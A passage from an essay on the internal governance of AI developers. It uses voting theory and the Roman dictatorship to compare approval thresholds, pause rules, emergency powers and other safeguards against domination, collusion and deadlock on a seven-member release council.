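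Courts don't need nearly as much permanent help. Federal judges can already appoint their own experts instead of relying on the ones each side pays, but they seldom do. In a dispute over whether to halt a model, a judge might have only a few days to find someone who understood it and had never worked for its developer. A standing list of vetted experts would save time, provided neither the developers nor the executive controlled who was on it.

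These experts would be hard to recruit because AI companies can pay several times a government salary. Anyone who hopes to join one of those companies later also has a reason to treat it leniently. Legislatures could hire experts late in their careers or pay them much more than other staff. Several states could also share a team, so that each state would pay less per expert and any one governor would find it somewhat harder to dismiss them.

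## How many must agree: weighing one failure against another

An auditor, trustee or regulator who can stop a release makes dangerous releases rarer but can also stop good ones. Likewise, if the council of seven raises its approval threshold from four votes to seven, a chair with three secret allies can no longer force a release through, but one stubborn or bribed member can block any release. A safeguard against collusion can therefore cause fragmentation.

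### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being overruled

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) compared two costs to work out which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing who would win the later votes.

External costs are what a person expects to lose when others make decisions against that person's wishes. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody would consent to their own loss.

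Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people who must agree, and steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs four votes out of seven, its supporters can turn to someone else when one member demands too much. If it needs all seven, they must win over every member, and the most stubborn one gets the best deal.

The best voting rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why this should usually be a simple majority. They expected people to want stricter rules for decisions that could do them great harm, and gave the example of towns that require near-consensus among the neighbours before changing how an owner may use a plot of land. A group should therefore normally have several voting rules, because some of its decisions are more dangerous than others.

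They also compared two ways of deciding without agreement. If any resident can order road repairs at the town's expense, each will have their own street repaired and everyone will pay too much. A commissioner with sole power over repairs would cost the average taxpayer less. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they accepted that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs matter, but pointed out that the dictator may impose large costs on everyone else.

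The theory fits an AI developer imperfectly. Unanimity protects council members from each other, but it doesn't protect people outside the council, who have no vote. The theory also assumes that the people choosing the rules can't predict which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock say it has little relevance where one lasting coalition already has a clear advantage, and a company's founders usually know quite well who will run it.

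### All must approve, or anyone may

People who want the same thing can still disagree about the facts. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied groups whose members share a goal but sometimes make mistakes. They compared three structures:

- In a hierarchy, a proposal passes from one level to the next and needs approval at every level.
- In a polyarchy, approval from any one member is enough.
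- In a committee, all the members review the proposal at once, and it passes if enough of them approve.

Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves 80% of safe releases and 30% of unsafe ones. If both must approve, 64% of safe releases and 9% of unsafe ones go ahead. If either may approve, the figures are 96% and 51%. When one approval is enough, more unsafe releases go ahead as the group grows, which is the unilateralist's curse again. With seven reviewers, 92% of unsafe releases would go ahead.

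The structures also differ in how many reviews they require and how long they take. In a hierarchy of seven levels, an unsafe proposal gets only 1.4 reviews on average, because the first refusal ends the process. A committee always carries out seven reviews, but it does them at the same time, so it finishes sooner when the proposal is good. If each review takes a week, the committee is done in one week, while a proposal that passes every level of the hierarchy takes seven. A developer could get some of both advantages by having one person screen out obvious failures before the committee meets.

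### The council of seven at each threshold

Suppose the council's seven members judge independently, and each approves a safe release with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. If p is the probability that one member approves, the probability that exactly j members approve is C(7, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(7 − j), where C(7, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of seven. The probability that a release passes is the sum of these probabilities for every j from the threshold to seven.

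The table also shows what happens if two colluders approve everything, or if two members refuse everything.

| Votes needed | Safe releases that pass | Unsafe releases that pass | Unsafe, with two colluders who always approve | Safe, with two members who always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 47.2% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 2.9% | 16.3% | 32.8% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
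| 7 | 21.0% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0% |

A simple majority works well when every member is honest, but two colluders can get almost half of all unsafe releases approved. Requiring five votes reduces that to about one in six. However, an honest council then refuses about one safe release in seven, and two members who refuse everything can block two-thirds of safe releases. Requiring unanimity almost always stops two colluders, but the council then approves almost nothing.

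The best threshold depends on what is at stake. Raising it from four votes to five changes the result only when exactly four members approve. That happens for 11.5% of safe releases and 9.7% of unsafe ones, so a four-to-three vote is very weak evidence of whether the model is safe. A five-to-two vote is much stronger evidence, because it is 11 times as likely for a safe release as for an unsafe one. The ratio is about 103 for a six-to-one vote and about 959 for a unanimous one.

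Sah and Stiglitz turn this into a general rule. They define β as the expected loss from unsafe proposals divided by the expected gain from safe ones, before anyone reviews them. The council should approve a release only if the vote favours safety by a ratio greater than β. For example, if nine proposals in ten are safe, the results are:

| Harm from an unsafe release, as a multiple of the gain from a safe one | β | Best threshold |
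|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 4 votes |
| 50 | 5.6 | 5 votes |
| 500 | 56 | 6 votes |
| 5,000 | 556 | 7 votes |
| 50,000 | 5,556 | Refuse every release |

In the last case, even a unanimous vote is not good enough evidence to justify the risk. Better safety tests would improve that evidence. If each member approved 95% of safe releases and only 5% of unsafe ones, five votes would be the best threshold whether the harm was 5,000 or 50,000 times the gain. The council could then use a lower threshold, with less risk of deadlock. This is a strong argument for spending money on tests before adding more vetoes.

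### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is shared error. A high threshold gives very little protection against a mistake that all members make together. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that all seven members follow the same briefing half the time, and that the briefing recommends 30% of unsafe releases. Under majority rule, 21% of unsafe releases would pass. Under unanimity, 15% would still pass, instead of the 0.02% expected if members always erred independently.

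The calculation also covers only one vote on each proposal. If a chair can submit the same unsafe release ten times, and the members judge it afresh each time, the release has a 25% chance of getting five votes at least once. A council should therefore refuse to reconsider a release unless the chair brings new evidence.

Members may also vote differently when the threshold changes. Sah and Stiglitz show that members like these do better to vote with their own evidence than against it, but they don't consider members who ignore their evidence. Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only if the other six have approved. A member who has doubts but trusts the others might reason that six approvals outweigh one bad impression, and approve too. If everyone reasons this way, the council will approve releases that several members think are unsafe.

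The model also leaves out hard bargaining, discussion, differences in expertise, and the possibility that the chair will ignore the vote. The percentages are therefore useful mainly for comparing thresholds, not for predicting how often a real council would go wrong.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

A council doesn't have to choose one threshold for everything. It could use the following rules:

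| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Pause a release for two weeks | 2 |
| Extend the pause once, for two more weeks | 3 |
| Approve a release | 4, or 5 if the possible harm is large |
| Change the rules | 6 |

A needless pause usually costs some money and then ends, so it is reasonable to let two people order one. A release may be impossible to undo, so it should need a majority. A change to the rules affects every later decision, and a chair can use one to turn a temporary majority into lasting control.

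Suppose members vote to pause any release they would refuse. If two votes are enough to order a pause, 99.6% of unsafe releases are paused, but so are 42% of safe ones. A safe release would wait about eight days on average, including extensions. The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to learn something, so the members who order a pause should have to name the test they want.

A high threshold for changing the rules is dangerous if the rules are already bad. Once a chair has secured favourable rules, the chair and one ally can block any change to them. The council should therefore get its rules right before it makes them hard to change. It should also keep the threshold for dismissing the chair at a simple majority.

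### A member who keeps pausing

Suppose one member works for a competitor, or hates the project, and wants to delay every release for as long as possible. If any one member could order a two-week pause and renew it without limit, that member could block a release for a year with 26 pauses, and the council would have unintentionally given every member a veto.

Under the rules in the table, this member needs one honest colleague to agree to the first pause and two to extend it. The average wait for a safe release rises from eight days to about 15, or to about 23 with two such members. These delays are annoying and sometimes expensive, but they always end.

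The rising threshold resembles one that the legal scholar Ackerman (2004) proposes in *The Emergency Constitution* for a government's powers after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months, but the next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and any later ones 80%. This makes it easy to act early on, when people know least, but requires those who want to continue later to persuade more of their opponents.

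Engineers change a model many times before release, so a member acting in bad faith could call each version a new proposal and pause it again. The chair could do the opposite and describe a new model as a minor update to one the council has already approved. Somebody who works for neither side, such as an outside evaluator, should decide which versions count as new.

Letting the chair punish members for abusive pauses would be a mistake, because a chair who could take away the right to pause would take it first from the members most likely to use it well.

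### When pausing is dangerous

A pause is usually the cautious choice, but there are exceptions. If an AI system is defending several hospitals against a cyberattack and two council members switch it off because they are worried about its behaviour, the attackers may get in. If each member has a 20% chance of wrongly wanting to switch it off, a two-vote rule leads to this mistake 42% of the time.

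Letting any four members lift a pause would help the hospitals, but it would also let a majority lift the pause on a reckless release. The exception therefore has to depend on what the system is doing. The council could decide in advance what "pause" means for each important system, so that pausing the hospitals' defences would switch them to an older, better-understood system instead of turning them off. Urgent repairs could be exempt from pauses for a few days, as long as someone other than the chair decides what counts as a repair.

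No list of exceptions will cover every case, and in a sudden emergency some members may be asleep or on a plane. If the council needs four votes and can reach only four of its seven members, any one of those four can block a necessary action. Some bodies deal with this by giving one person emergency powers for a short time, a practice the Roman Republic used for about three centuries.

### The Roman dictatorship

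Rome normally divided executive power among elected magistrates, most of whom could act independently of one another. In a crisis, the Senate could advise the two consuls, the most senior of the regular magistrates, to appoint a dictator to deal with it. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 70 men who served roughly 85 terms as dictator between 501 and 202 BC. None of them seized the state. (The records for the earliest dictators are unreliable, because Romans wrote them down much later.)

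Several limits applied:

1. A consul chose the dictator and could not choose himself.
2. The dictator had power over one task, usually a war, and was supposed to resign when it was done.
3. He served for six months at most. Some historians doubt that this was a fixed rule, but most dictators left quickly in any case.
4. The other magistrates stayed in office. They included the tribunes, who could obstruct a dictator to protect the people.
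5. He could not make laws by himself, and he depended on the Senate for money.

Ackerman thinks the first limit gave the consuls a good reason to resist appointing a dictator unless they needed one. The second limit also had some force. In 363 BC, a dictator whose only task was to hammer a nail into a temple wall as a religious rite tried to raise an army. He had to resign, and faced prosecution the following year. But whoever appointed a dictator could lie about the task. In 352 BC, a consul appointed one officially to fight a war, but really to get two aristocrats elected as consuls.

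Devereaux argues that these dictators could not have taken over the state even if they had wanted to. Their soldiers were citizens who would have had to turn against their own assemblies, and a few months was too short to win their personal loyalty. Dictators also had something to gain by leaving early. Cincinnatus gave up the office after 15 days in 458 BC, and Romans admired him for centuries.

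The Romans also had trouble when they divided emergency power. In 217 BC, during the war against Hannibal, they gave Minucius, the deputy of the dictator Fabius, the same powers as Fabius. Minucius was less careful, and Fabius soon had to rescue him.

### How the office ended

After 202 BC, Rome appointed no dictators for more than a century. Its wars now took place far away and lasted for years, so it relied on commanders with longer terms.

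In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title of dictator after capturing Rome in a civil war. While his soldiers were killing his opponents, an assembly passed a law that gave him the office and the task of reforming the constitution. This broke the old procedure in several ways, and the task was so broad that it hardly limited him. Devereaux regards it as a new office with an old name. Sulla eventually resigned, but he had shown other generals that they could seize power the same way.

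Julius Caesar first served as dictator for 11 days in 49 BC, to hold elections. He became dictator again the next year, received a ten-year term in 46 BC, and became dictator for life early in 44 BC. Assassins killed him within two months, and Rome then abolished the office.

### What an expiry date can do

An expiry date means the leader must ask for more time, as a founder must when special votes are due to expire. Because other people decide whether to grant it, the leader also has a reason to behave well.

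This works only if those people are free to refuse. Caesar's terms had end dates at first, but he had become powerful enough to get longer ones. Sulla's power came from his army, so he would still have had that power without the title. Even in a democracy, renewal can become routine. Ackerman notes that Israel had been in an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration lasted at most a year, but a simple majority in parliament could renew it indefinitely.

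A rising threshold is a partial answer. On the council of seven, Ackerman's percentages would require four votes for the first extension, five for each of the next two and six after that. Suppose the emergency is over, but two allies of the leader always vote to continue, and each of the other five members has a 30% chance of wrongly agreeing. An extension then passes 47% of the time if it needs four votes and 3% of the time if it needs six.

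Some emergencies do last, though. If this one is real, and all seven members are honest and each is right 80% of the time, an extension that needs six votes fails 42% of the time. Any two members could also block the extension together and demand favours for their consent. Ackerman admits that his rule would increase the executive's temptation to hide its mistakes, so he combines it with minority control of information. He also rejects the Roman practice of bringing in a new leader for the crisis, because a country that already has a leader like Churchill should keep him.

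For AI, the greatest weakness of an expiry date on emergency powers is that it can't undo what a leader has already done, such as releasing a model. A chair with emergency control of an AI developer might also be able to train a loyal AI workforce in six months, which was too little time for a Roman dictator to build a loyal army. The council should therefore limit emergency powers to halting, isolating and repairing systems, and never extend them to training new models, hiring and firing, or changing the rules. The council could also copy the Romans by having one person declare the emergency and another use the powers, though this would achieve little if the two were allies.

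### The main safeguards compared

The entries in this table are judgements, and many depend on details such as who makes the appointments. Independent auditors have the fewest drawbacks, because they add information without necessarily adding a veto.

| Safeguard | Domination | Collusion | Single-leader failure | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More votes to approve a release | Helps | Helps | Helps | Harms |
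| Short pauses that two members can order | Helps | Helps | Helps | Harms if members can repeat them without limit |
| More votes to change the rules | Helps early, harms once the rules favour the leader | Helps early | Little effect | Harms |
| A fully informed deputy | Little effect if the leader picks the deputy | Little effect | Helps | Harms if either can act alone |
| Fixed terms and rotation | Helps, but harms if the chair is exempt | Helps | Helps | Harms if seats stay empty |
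| Different bodies appoint different members | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Harms if the bodies leave seats empty |
| A mission guardian that can replace the board | Helps if it is independent | Helps if it is independent | Helps | Harms if it adds a veto |
| Recorded votes with written reasons | Helps, but exposes opponents to retaliation | Helps investigators, but lets a briber check votes | Helps | Little effect |
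| Independent auditors | Helps | Helps | Helps | Little effect, unless they have a veto |
| Emergency powers that expire | Harms | Little effect | Harms | Helps |
| Merging rival AI projects | Harms | Harms | Harms | Helps |
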